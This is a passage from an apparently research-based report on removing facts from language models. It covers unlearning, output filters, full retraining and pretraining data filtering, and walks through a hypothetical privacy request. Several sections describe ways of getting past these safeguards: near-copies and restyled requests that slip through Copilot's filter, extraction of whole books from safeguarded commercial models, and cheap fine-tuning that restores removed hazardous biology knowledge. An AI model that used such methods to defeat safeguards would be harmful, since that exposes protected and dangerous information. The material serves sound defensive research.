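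### Methods built to resist relearning

Xiao and colleagues turned their finding into a method, minor component unlearning (MCU). It subtracts the dominant components from a layer's values before calculating the forget loss:

h − Σ⟨h, v_k⟩·v_k

Here h is the list of values, v₀ is the direction of their average, and v₁, v₂ and so on are the strongest components. The sum covers 8 or 32 directions in the main tests. The loss then pushes mainly along the minor components.

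They tested MCU as Deeb and Roger had proposed, by training on 80% of the forgotten facts and scoring the other 20%. The training lasted 100 passes through the facts for WMDP and 30 for the dates of historical events. The table gives the accuracy after this training. MLP Breaking trains parts of the model to produce values unlike their original ones. CIR, which Sondej and Yang published in 2025, filters dominant components out of the weight updates instead of the loss.

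| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8% | 58.8% | 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 52.0% | 57.5% | 49.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 28.5% | 31.4% | 36.9% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

MCU alone achieves little, and CIR accounts for most of the improvement. Xiao and colleagues call SAM's benefits inconsistent, but SAM combined with CIR beats MCU on the cybersecurity questions. The scored part contains only about 41 cybersecurity and 29 biology questions, so MCU's advantage over CIR alone amounts to about two questions in one set and one in the other.

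A control experiment better supports the explanation behind the method. When Xiao and colleagues subtracted 32 random directions instead of the dominant ones, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions returned to 37.6%, about the same as without MCU. They also tested an attack that uses the original model, training the unlearned model to reproduce the original's internal values. Accuracy reached 28.7% on cybersecurity and 28.0% on biology. They consider this a stronger attack than ordinary relearning, but it recovered less accuracy on cybersecurity.

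Other methods from 2026 have gained less or faced shorter tests:

- *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) used 64 updates on 40 of 400 forgotten TOFU questions. On a scale from 0 for no recovery to 1 for full recovery, its addition to SimNPO lowered the average by 0.10, and the reduction appeared in all three repetitions.
- *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports 58.4% accuracy on WMDP's biology questions after 100 updates, compared with 64.5% for gradient ascent. Guessing gives 25%, so about 85% of gradient ascent's margin over guessing had returned here too.
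- *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) describes an addition to existing methods that reduced recovery after both harmful and harmless fine-tuning, for every method it was combined with.
- *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that scored best of eight in a TOFU test before relearning, but lost ground after a single pass through the forget set.

These results all come from the methods' own developers, and broader tests of older methods are discouraging. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) trained unlearned models on WMDP's biology material for up to 510 updates. Some methods slowed relearning at small learning rates, but none prevented it once the researchers tried enough rates. A developer who tests only one learning rate can therefore mistake slow recovery for removal. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), dozens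 of updates have consistently been enough to undo the best methods, and no benchmark has yet thoroughly compared the different types of method.

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that neither its own method nor the earlier ones withstood 200 updates, but it offers providers a practical workaround, which is to save the change that unlearning made to the weights and add it again after a customer's fine-tuning. Adding it back lowered accuracy on the biology questions even when the fine-tuning had used the forget set itself. Pruitt's company could do this with every customer's copy because it keeps the weights, but it could not do so for an open-weight model.

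### What evidence of removal would look like

Resistance to relearning does not prove removal, because a model that learns slowly may still hold the old facts. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs the opposite case, in which a model has no information about a dataset and still learns it in a single update. A better sign of removal is that training on other material brings back no more of the forgotten facts than it does in a reference model. Yoon and colleagues' control met this standard, with no names recovered.

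A tester can also look for the information inside the model. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) feed the same question and answer to the original model, the reference model and the unlearned one. At one layer, they replace the original model's values with the reference model's and record how far the log-probability of the correct answer falls. They then repeat this with the unlearned model's values. If the log-probability falls by 2.0 with the reference model's values and by 0.5 with the unlearned model's, the layer scores 0.5 / 2.0, or 0.25, and the original model can still use most of the information there. The final score, from 0 (intact) to 1 (erased), combines the layers, giving more weight to those where the reference model's values cause a larger fall.

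On TOFU, with a model of about 1 billion weights, the best settings for each method scored between 0.25 and 0.87. NPO reached 0.62, SimNPO 0.74 and AltPO 0.82. A cutoff of 0.77 best separated models trained on the forgotten authors from models that were not. Training on "I don't know" did worst. One model trained this way scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions, but below 0.05 on each of names, book titles and biographical details.

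AltPO's score is some of the best evidence that further training can remove information, but it covers only facts the model learned late, through fine-tuning. A high score can also be misleading. UNDIAL scored highest, yet the model it produced still differed sharply from the reference model in tests of whether particular texts had been in the training data. An unlearned model might also keep a fact in a form that the original model's later layers can't decode.

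Convincing evidence of removal would therefore combine both kinds of test, using facts the model learned in pretraining. The testers should be independent of the method's developers, know how it works, and try several learning rates as well as harmless text in familiar sentence forms. They would also need a reference model that had never seen the facts, and few can afford to train one except at a small scale.

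## Filtering what the model says

It is hard to get good evidence that further training removed a fact, and the company has only a month to stop its chatbot from naming Duluth. A filter is easier to build. It does not change the model's weights, so its value depends on how many unwanted answers it blocks and how many harmless ones it blocks by mistake.

### Matching protected text

The most literal kind of filter compares each answer with a list of protected text. If the company puts the obituary on the list, the filter can block any answer that shares, say, ten consecutive words with it. Lowering that limit would also block stock phrases found in thousands of obituaries, and raising it would let longer excerpts through. In 2022, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had an optional filter that blocked suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code.

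*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a problem with checking finished text. If a model assigns a very high probability to a memorized passage, it may write the same passage at every new attempt, and the user never gets an answer. The paper presents MemFree decoding, a filter that works while the model is writing. Before the model adds a token, the software checks whether that token and the nine before it appear in the same sequence in an index of the training data. If they do, the software sets the token's probability to zero, and the model has to continue with a different one.

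The index has to be small and fast, so they used a Bloom filter, which is a long row of bits that all start at 0. For each stored sequence, k fixed formulas calculate k positions in the row, and the software sets those bits to 1. To check a new sequence, it calculates that sequence's positions. If any of these bits is 0, the sequence is not in the index. If all are 1, it probably is, but other sequences may have set the same bits by chance. With m bits and N stored sequences, the probability of such a false match is about

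(1 − e^(−kN/m))^k

With 10 bits per sequence and k = 7, the false-match rate is 0.8%. A false match does little harm, because the model only has to choose another word.

For an 800-gigabyte training set, the index took up 40.5 gigabytes, or 1.6 gigabytes without sequences that appear only once. The smaller index makes sense because models mostly memorize repeated text. But it could omit most of an obituary that appeared on a single website, so the company would have to add Pruitt's four documents itself.

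The filter blocked exact copies, but close copies still got through. When the filter blocks the tenth token, a model can write a synonym or a misspelling and then return to the original text. Ippolito and colleagues gave models with 125 million to 6 billion weights the first 50 tokens of passages from their training data. They compared the next 50 tokens each model wrote with the original using BLEU, which scores shared word sequences from 0 to 1. With the filter on, the average score stayed near 0.6 for every size of model. They counted any text scoring above 0.75 as a near-copy, but they chose that cutoff by looking at examples and warn that people might not call every such text a copy.

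Copilot's filter had the same weakness. It blocked a famous piece of code in its usual form but let it through when the researchers asked for it in a slightly different style. Sometimes Copilot changed a few capitals or spaces without being asked, and that was enough to get past the filter.

A list of protected text therefore suits a complaint about exact copying, but it does almost nothing to stop a model from outputting Pruitt's birthplace, which takes only one word.

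### Blocking a name

A cruder way to suppress a fact, however it is worded, is to block the name of the person it concerns. OpenAI did this in ChatGPT. Users discovered the block in late November 2024, when the chatbot could not write "David Mayer". According to a report in the AI Incident Database, it stopped partway through its answer, deleted the text it had shown and displayed an error message. Users soon found five more names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

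Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traces the practice to Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison for bribery, when he had exposed misconduct at a company. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Turley, a law professor, had written about ChatGPT inventing a sexual harassment scandal involving him. OpenAI did not explain the list of names, but said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. It fixed that name within days, but several of the others still didn't work on December 4, as The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported.

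The block applied only to the ChatGPT apps (Willison, 2024). It did not affect the API, which other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models. The model itself could still write all six names, and a filter protects only the products that include it.

Blocking a name also affects everyone who shares it. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer. It also warns that someone could put a blocked name on a web page to stop ChatGPT from reading the page. The block also made strangers curious about the people whose names were blocked.

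Pruitt's company has promised to keep facts about her work, so it can't block every answer that names her. Blocking answers that contain both her name and the name of a city would stop the chatbot from mentioning a talk she gave in Chicago, and would miss the one-word answer "Duluth" when her name is only in the question. The filter has to check whether the question and answer together reveal her birthplace, which takes something closer to a language model.

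### A second model as the filter

Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, tested this kind of filter on TOFU's invented authors. They used a version of Llama 2 that had learned about all 200 authors and did no further training to make it forget any. In one test, a second model, either GPT-4 or an ordinary Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, checked whether each answer contained information about any of the listed authors. They also trained a small classifier on top of Llama 2 and wrote a simple search for the authors' names. The table gives the share of questions about the listed authors that the system refused to answer, and the share of questions about the remaining authors that it answered correctly.

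| Filter | Refused: 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors | Correct on the rest: 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95% | 97.5% | 92.2% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 | 82.5% | 99.5% | 92.5% | 75.3% | 9.9% | 21.2% |
| Trained classifier | 97% | 99% | 97% | 99% | 99% | 93% |
| Name search | 100% | 94% | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A high refusal rate means little by itself. With ten names on the list, ordinary Llama 2 blocked nearly everything about them, but also most of the legitimate answers. The classifier largely solved this problem and could be trained on a single graphics processor. GPT-4 also did well, but it may have had an unfair advantage because it had written the biographies of TOFU's fictional authors. Thaker and colleagues add that a hospital could not send private patient data to an outside company's model for filtering.

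For WMDP's multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, the filter checked the questions instead of the answers, because each answer is a single letter with no content to filter. Llama 2 judged whether each question would suit a general college exam in biology or computer science. If not, the software prompted the main model to give a random incorrect answer.

### Instructions in the prompt

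The simplest option is to instruct the model not to use the information. Thaker and colleagues repeated the Harry Potter experiment with a short instruction to answer as if the model had no knowledge of the books. This halved the familiarity score of the same Llama 2 model that Eldan and Russinovich had trained, but 20 updates of Eldan and Russinovich's further training worked better. Larger models followed the instruction more closely. With the instruction, the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 scored better than the original model did after those 20 updates, and GPT-4 scored better than every version of Llama 2, including the ones with further training. Current models follow instructions much better than Llama 2 did, so a prompt probably works better today than these figures suggest.

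The instruction also made answers to unrelated questions worse. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test with four choices per question, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 57.7% to 18.9%, which is worse than guessing. On TOFU, a one-line instruction did not change the model's answers.

For WMDP, the instruction was to answer incorrectly if a question could help someone make a weapon. The next table compares this instruction with the question filter and with RMU, which scrambles a layer's internal values. Lower scores are better in the first three columns, and higher scores are better in the last two.

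| Method | Hazardous biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | College biology | Virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 44.0% | 45.8% | 68.1% | 52.4% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 45.8% | 63.2% | 25.9% |
| Instruction | 48.7% | 39.8% | 39.0% | 54.9% | 41.6% |
| Filter on questions | 47.5% | 37.4% | 35.3% | 66.7% | 48.2% |

Thaker and colleagues conclude that prompts and filters can achieve results comparable to further training. That is fair for TOFU but overstates the filter's performance on hazardous biology, where it closed less than half of the gap between the original score and random guessing, while RMU closed more than four fifths. The filter did better than RMU in chemistry, but this is weak evidence in its favor because RMU's developers had not tried to remove chemistry. The filter did preserve ordinary knowledge better than RMU, especially in virology.

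### What this implies about the benchmarks

A filter does not change the model's weights, so passing a test that a filter could also pass is not evidence of removal. Most of the tests that developers of unlearning methods used at the time had this limitation because they measured only outputs. Thaker and colleagues asked for measures that can distinguish filtering from removal. Relearning tests can do this because they work directly on the weights.

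The results also showed that filters could use shortcuts to do well on the benchmarks. Searching for names worked on TOFU because nearly every question named exactly one author, but real questions about a person often don't. WMDP divided what to forget from what to keep by separating expert questions from college ones, so the filter only had to tell those apart and didn't have to recognize danger.

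TOFU's Forget Quality is stricter, since it compares a model with one that was never trained on the authors. The two prompt-based methods in the 2026 study by Gupta and colleagues failed this test on larger forget sets. Thaker and colleagues accept that their filters would fail it too, but argue that ordinary users have no such reference model to compare with. They also assumed that users ask normal questions and don't try to get around the safeguards, which is reasonable for most customers but not for the people a filter most needs to stop.

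### Song lyrics and whole books

A company can commit itself to filtering when it defends a lawsuit. In October 2023, Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over the lyrics of 499 works. Anthropic replied that it had always had safeguards against reproducing lyrics, and that any failure was "a 'bug,' not a 'feature'", as TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* reports.

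In an agreement that the court approved in January 2025, Anthropic promised to keep these safeguards and apply them to future models. The agreement doesn't guarantee that lyrics will never appear. If the publishers think the safeguards are failing, they can notify Anthropic in writing. The company must then investigate quickly and explain in detail what it will do, or state that it will not act (PPC Land, *Concord Music and Anthropic reach partial agreement in copyright infringement case*). The agreement contains no admission of fault and leaves open whether Anthropic may train on the lyrics (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains “already implemented Guardrails*, 2024).

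The dispute over training has continued. In March 2025 the judge refused to ban training on the lyrics while the case was pending, because money could make up for any harm, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers’ $3B lyrics suit*. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) reports that in October the court accepted the publishers' allegations about the safeguards as enough, at that stage, to plausibly allege that Anthropic knew its users were receiving copyrighted lyrics.

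In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers say that Claude gave them exact or nearly exact lyrics to all 499 works when they asked directly. This is one side's account. They also call the safeguards "after-the-fact", so the count doesn't measure how well the current safeguards work.

At a hearing in 2026, the judge seemed open to the argument that training on lyrics is fair use, and said that AI "mash-up" lyrics might be too, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a later hearing she complained that she could not get clear answers about which categories of output were at issue. Her eventual ruling on which outputs are fair use matters for filters, because blocking near-exact lyrics is much easier than blocking every song that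 borrows from them. Bogen and colleagues point out that no formula can determine when two works are similar enough to infringe copyright.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports independent tests of four commercial models, all with safeguards, in the late summer of 2025. The researchers recovered between 4% and 96% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word, depending on the model. Two of the models produced most of the book without the researchers having to bypass any safeguard. Most of the experiments with 11 copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the figures are not a ranking. Companies have since replaced these models, but the procedure still worked on some of the systems three months after the researchers notified the companies in September 2025.

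### Leaks and false alarms

Even a very accurate filter makes many mistakes if enough people use it. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day and 1 in 10,000 is for a protected item. A filter that catches 99.9% of those 1,000 requests still lets one through every day. A leak a day may be tolerable for a song, but even one leak of a private address may be too many, because whoever gets it can publish it.

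The other 9,999,000 requests are harmless. If the filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of them, it refuses about 10,000 legitimate requests a day, or ten for every correct refusal. With r for the share of requests that seek the item, c for the catch rate and f for the false alarm rate, the share of refusals that are correct is

r·c / (r·c + (1 − r)·f)

Here it is about 9%. Making the filter stricter usually raises both c and f. If a stricter setting caught 99.99% and wrongly blocked 1%, the filter would miss one leak every ten days and wrongly refuse 100,000 requests a day.

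A filter for Pruitt can avoid most of these false alarms by working in two steps. A cheap search first looks for her name in the conversation. If it finds the name, a second model checks whether the answer gives her birthplace. Very few requests reach the second model, which also saves money. However, the search misses questions that identify her without naming her, for example by her father's name or her job. The company can add such descriptions to the search, though it won't think of all of them.

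If three people a day ask where Pruitt was born, a filter that catches 99.9% of leaks will miss about one a year. To show that its filter is that reliable, the company needs enough tests. If the filter catches every leak in n independent tests, the company can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 3/n. The 600 answers in its specification could therefore show a miss rate below 0.5%, but showing one below 0.1% would take about 3,000. Even the 0.5% figure is optimistic, because the 600 answers come from only 30 questions and so are not fully independent.

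A filter's failures aren't independent. A filter that misses one wording will often miss it every time, and the person who found that wording can share it. So a catch rate measured on ordinary questions is a poor guide to how well the filter will stop someone determined to get an answer.

### What a filter has to contain, and where it stops working

A filter needs some description of what it is meant to hide. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman. The filter has to recognize him, and its developers probably trained it on pictures of him, so the system as a whole still contains the information even if the image model does not. A prompt that lists what the model must not reveal also keeps that information in the system.

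Encoding the list helps only a little. Nobody can read sentences out of a Bloom filter, but anyone who obtains a copy can test guesses against it. If the company stored "Wilma Pruitt was born in Duluth", someone could try every city in Minnesota within a second. Blocking any birthplace given for Pruitt, as the specification requires, avoids this problem because the filter then needs her name but not her birthplace. The list of names is still sensitive, because it identifies people who asked for protection.

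A filter also works only where the company runs it, so it no longer protects the information if the company releases the weights. Further training changes the weights themselves, so its effect remains after release, although people can often undo it.

### When a filter is enough

Within those limits, filters have advantages over further training. A developer can add a name to a filter in minutes and remove it if blocking it was a mistake, as OpenAI did with "David Mayer". Further training is harder to undo unless the developer saved the old weights. A filter can also give a fixed refusal, whereas Thaker and colleagues found that models with further training were more likely to make up an answer.

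For some complaints, a filter is also the most direct remedy. Hood objected to a false statement that ChatGPT had invented, so there may have been no false document to delete, and a model with less information about him might have invented more. He needed the statement to stop appearing, and OpenAI met his 28-day deadline.

Thaker and colleagues also suggest using prompts as a temporary measure until a developer can train the model further. In Pruitt's case, the company can install the two-step filter within the month and keep it running until the next full retraining. The company should withhold each answer until the check is complete, because a chatbot that shows its text word by word could display "Duluth" before the filter deletes it.

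## Full retraining: the procedure and what it achieves

The company has promised Pruitt that its next full retraining will remove the influence of the four documents. To do this, it has to find the documents and all their copies, delete them, and discard the old weights and everything derived from them. It then trains a new model from random weights and compares it with the old one.

### Finding and deleting the documents

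The company first searches its training data for Pruitt's name, including initials and misspellings. This should turn up the four documents and some copies, because obituary sites often republish each other's text. A program that looks only for identical files would miss a near-duplicate in which one site corrected a date. A common solution is to cut each text into overlapping runs of, say, five words and calculate what share of the runs two texts have in common:

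|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B are the sets of five-word runs in the two texts. A 300-word obituary has 296 runs. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the two versions share 291 of 301 distinct runs, or 97%. A translation shares almost none, but the search for her name would probably find it. Both searches could miss a retelling that calls her only "his daughter".

The company has to repeat the search for every stage of training, because the obituary could also be in the data for later fine-tuning. It also needs to have kept the rest of the data, a requirement that *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) calls the main drawback of retraining. A company that deletes its training data after use, perhaps to protect people's privacy, can't use this remedy.

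### What to discard with the old model

Retraining from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, would save a lot of time. But if the checkpoint was saved after the model trained on the newspaper profile, the profile has already influenced its weights, and the new model will inherit that influence. Any other model that started from the old weights, such as one that scores answers during later training, also carries that influence.

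Text that the old model wrote is easier to overlook. Suppose the company used the old model to write a million practice conversations for the new one, and a character in one of them mentions "Wilma Pruitt, the Duluth native". The new model would learn her birthplace even though the company had deleted all four documents. A search for her name would find that conversation. But the documents may also have influenced the old model's writing in ways that no search can detect, so strict removal would mean discarding all of its text. This influence is presumably negligible for one birthplace, but it may not be for a whole subject such as virology.

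Companies train new models on text from older ones. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated some of the model's training data, although the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training data. OpenAI may also train on people's ChatGPT conversations, depending on their settings. If Pruitt's company trains on conversations too, one in which the old chatbot told someone "Duluth" is a fifth document to delete.

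### Why the guarantee holds

Full retraining automatically meets the strict definition of unlearning that Bourtoule and colleagues used, because it trains a model only on the remaining data. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (2023) calls this "exact unlearning".

The new weights depend only on the random starting values, the retain set, and the training procedure with its random choices. If all four documents had given Pruitt's birthplace as Fargo, the company would still have deleted them, and the rest of the training would have been the same. The new weights therefore can't help anyone tell whether the documents said Duluth or Fargo, unless something in the retain set reveals it. Deeb and Roger wrote this condition as I(U(θ); Y) = 0. They could only estimate how far each further-training method fell short of it, but with full retraining it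 follows from the procedure.

The guarantee covers only the influence of the deleted documents. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) explains that a retrained model may still answer some questions about the forget set correctly because it generalizes from other data. The guarantee also doesn't cover copies of those documents that the search missed.

The final comparison therefore mainly checks whether the search missed anything. The company asks the new model the questions from its specification, about Pruitt and about the 50 invented Minnesotans. If the model answers "Duluth" much more often for Pruitt than for the others, a copy, a clue or some text from the old model probably remained in the data. The company also compares the new model's general abilities with the old one's, to see whether the deletions did any damage. Deleting four documents won't have done any,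 but removing a whole subject can mean deleting millions.

### Deep Ignorance: removing a subject

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the best-documented test of such a removal in *Deep Ignorance*, a project of the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. To remove the subject matter of WMDP's biology questions, they used data filtering, which, unlike output filtering, deletes documents before training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion from a smaller selection with more scientific and instructional text.

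There were hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so the researchers designed a filter with two stages. In the first stage, a language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific papers on the unwanted subject, and software flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms. For the second stage, the researchers trained a small classifier on about 198,000 labeled documents to identify which flagged documents were really about the subject. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training a model.

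The strong filter used only the first stage and deleted every document it flagged, which was 8.42% of the main dataset and 9.36% of the final one. The weak filter did the same with the main dataset, but in the final one it ran the classifier on the flagged documents and deleted only 4.96% of the dataset. Almost half of the documents flagged there passed the classifier, so the strong filter probably deleted a lot of harmless biology.

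O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of other abilities on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, but they warn that deleting so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss.

Measuring the loss of hazardous knowledge was harder, because picking the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a test that presented each option separately and compared the probabilities the model gave them. The filtered models scored close to chance on this test. On multiple-choice questions, they scored above chance but still below the unfiltered model.

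They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a kind of further training that, like RMU, scrambles the model's internal values on hazardous text. In earlier tests, circuit breaking had resisted tampering better than other methods. Before any tampering, it did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the second test.

### What 10,000 steps of fine-tuning showed

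O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the removed subject. They made two passes through the 24,453 papers that had supplied the key terms, for about 10,000 updates on 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models protected only after training.

All this text was about the removed subject, so the test mostly shows how quickly a model can learn that subject. A second test, in which the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles instead, is better evidence about hidden information. The circuit-breaking models soon regained the hazardous knowledge, much as unlearned models had when Doshi and Cooper Stickland trained them on ordinary web pages. The filtered models' scores did not change, apparently because those models had little hidden knowledge to restore.

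This resistance is less impressive when measured by the money needed to overcome it. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing the filter in this way would cost less than $100 in computing. They put the number of updates needed to restore the lost performance at about 10,000. O'Brien and colleagues agree that anyone who can run 100 updates can probably run thousands. They think good training text is the bigger obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Those datasets now exist, but a person who wants real weapons knowledge would have to find text that is harder to get.

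The test also favored the filter, because the key terms, the fine-tuning text and the questions all came from the same benchmark. A developer who can't describe the unwanted subject as well should expect a weaker result. The models were also fairly weak for their size, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one got half of the WMDP biology questions right.

### What filtering did not prevent

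The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of papers about the removed subject, and the filtered models answered well when given the right summary. This matters because many AI systems can now search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could also find the text without the model.

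Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the supplied summaries. The combination resisted several other attacks better than either method alone, but no model withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning on the subject with a summary in the prompt.

A filtered model's ability to use supplied text can be an advantage for a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could train one filtered model and give only trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, a database of the missing material.

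They also tried teaching a model falsehoods about the subject instead of just leaving it ignorant. They had another model rewrite the 24,453 papers in two ways, one with errors that a layperson wouldn't notice and one with drastic changes and constant references to high school cell biology. Then they mixed these false papers into the last part of training. The resulting models seemed to learn the real subject slightly more slowly, but the method didn't convincingly improve on filtering alone. Fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess the answers, and that rewriting papers one at a time didn't produce a coherent false belief.

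Data filtering may also work only for some kinds of content. In earlier studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model learns precise scientific facts from a small number of documents but can pick up a tendency such as rudeness almost anywhere. If they are right, retraining is a good way to remove Pruitt's birthplace but a bad way to remove an abusive tone.

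### Choosing what to delete

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, found a similar but much smaller effect. The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on all the data and the other without text that a classifier had flagged as useful for making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They replaced the removed documents with others so that both models trained on the same number. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, prose and code. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering cut the margin over guessing by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8.

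They had first compared six ways of finding harmful documents, from matching a list of dangerous names to asking a large model about each document. The large model did best on a set of test documents, but versions of the same model had written those documents. When they used it to check what a small classifier had flagged, filtering no longer reduced hazardous knowledge and seemed to increase it slightly. This is probably because real web pages differ too much from the invented test documents. A company should therefore test its search on real pages, for example by hiding a few known documents in the data and counting how many the search finds.

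Deleting whole documents can also miss information that appears briefly in documents about something else. The early language model GPT-2 was trained on English documents, but some contained a line or two of French, and the model picked up basic French from them. Rathi and Radford (2026) used a more precise method in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed single words and phrases about medicine, left the rest of each document in place, and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights.

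They tried this in two ways. In loss masking, the medical words stay in the model's input, but training does not correct its predictions of them. In removal, a blank marker replaces the words, so the model never receives them. For Pruitt, the company would have to choose removal. If the profile contained "born in Duluth, on the shore of Lake Superior", loss masking would leave "Duluth" in the text. The guarantee would no longer hold, because "Duluth" could still affect how the model learned the words after it.

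Removing single words worked better than deleting documents. Rathi and Radford compared the two methods by calculating how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For their largest model, this was one 7,000th of the original amount with word removal and about one 30th with document filtering. The difference was smaller on two medical exams, where models from both kinds of filtering scored close to chance, though word removal produced lower scores on one of them. Word removal also harmed performance on biology less, which was the closest subject Rathi and Radford wanted to keep.

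### Do the results hold for larger models?

Filtering seems to have a larger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford found this in models of up to 1.8 billion weights, and Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found it in models of up to 5 billion in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. As models grew, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on everything else. This is likely because larger models learn more from the same documents and so lose more without them.

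Maiwald and colleagues saw the same in models that process proteins instead of sentences. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. As model size increased, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Most of the effect came from the virus family that includes HIV, so the average is weak evidence about other families.

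But fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, and cost at most about $80 even for the largest model. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) had already warned that this might be possible. Virus sequences are widely available, so the obstacle O'Brien and colleagues hope for, a shortage of training text, is weaker here.

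It is unclear whether filtered-out information is harder to restore in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to the amount of data in their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. The two groups chose the amount of training data differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Both studies, and *Deep Ignorance*, used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

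### Suppression during training

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make filtered models more resistant by also training them against the unwanted subject. They deleted medical documents from the training data but set some of them aside. After every 50 ordinary updates, they ran one gradient ascent update on the documents they had set aside. They then measured how much medical text each model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. The table gives the results for models with about 1 billion weights. A positive change in loss means the model did worse than the unfiltered one.

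| Method | Medical text needed | Change in loss, general text | Change in loss, biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting documents | 0.10 million tokens | −0.02 | +0.44 |
| Removing words | 0.23 million | +0.06 | +1.01 |
| Deleting documents, then RMU | 0.15 million | +0.06 | +1.13 |
| Deleting documents, with gradient ascent during training | 2.09 million | +0.01 | +0.59 |

Gradient ascent during training made the model about 20 times as hard to restore as deleting documents alone. Gradient ascent after training tends to ruin a model, but using it during training did little damage to general abilities, perhaps because ordinary training kept repairing them. Still, 2.09 million tokens are only about 0.01% of the text these models trained on.

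All these amounts are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the models were smaller and the target was easier to reach. Training on medical papers also teaches a model their style and layout, so it can probably get better at predicting the papers well before it can answer medical questions.

The method loses full retraining's guarantee of strict removal, because gradient ascent uses the unwanted documents to adjust the weights. This is acceptable for hazardous knowledge, where the aim is to make misuse difficult. But it would not keep the company's promise to Pruitt, whose documents would still have shaped the new model.

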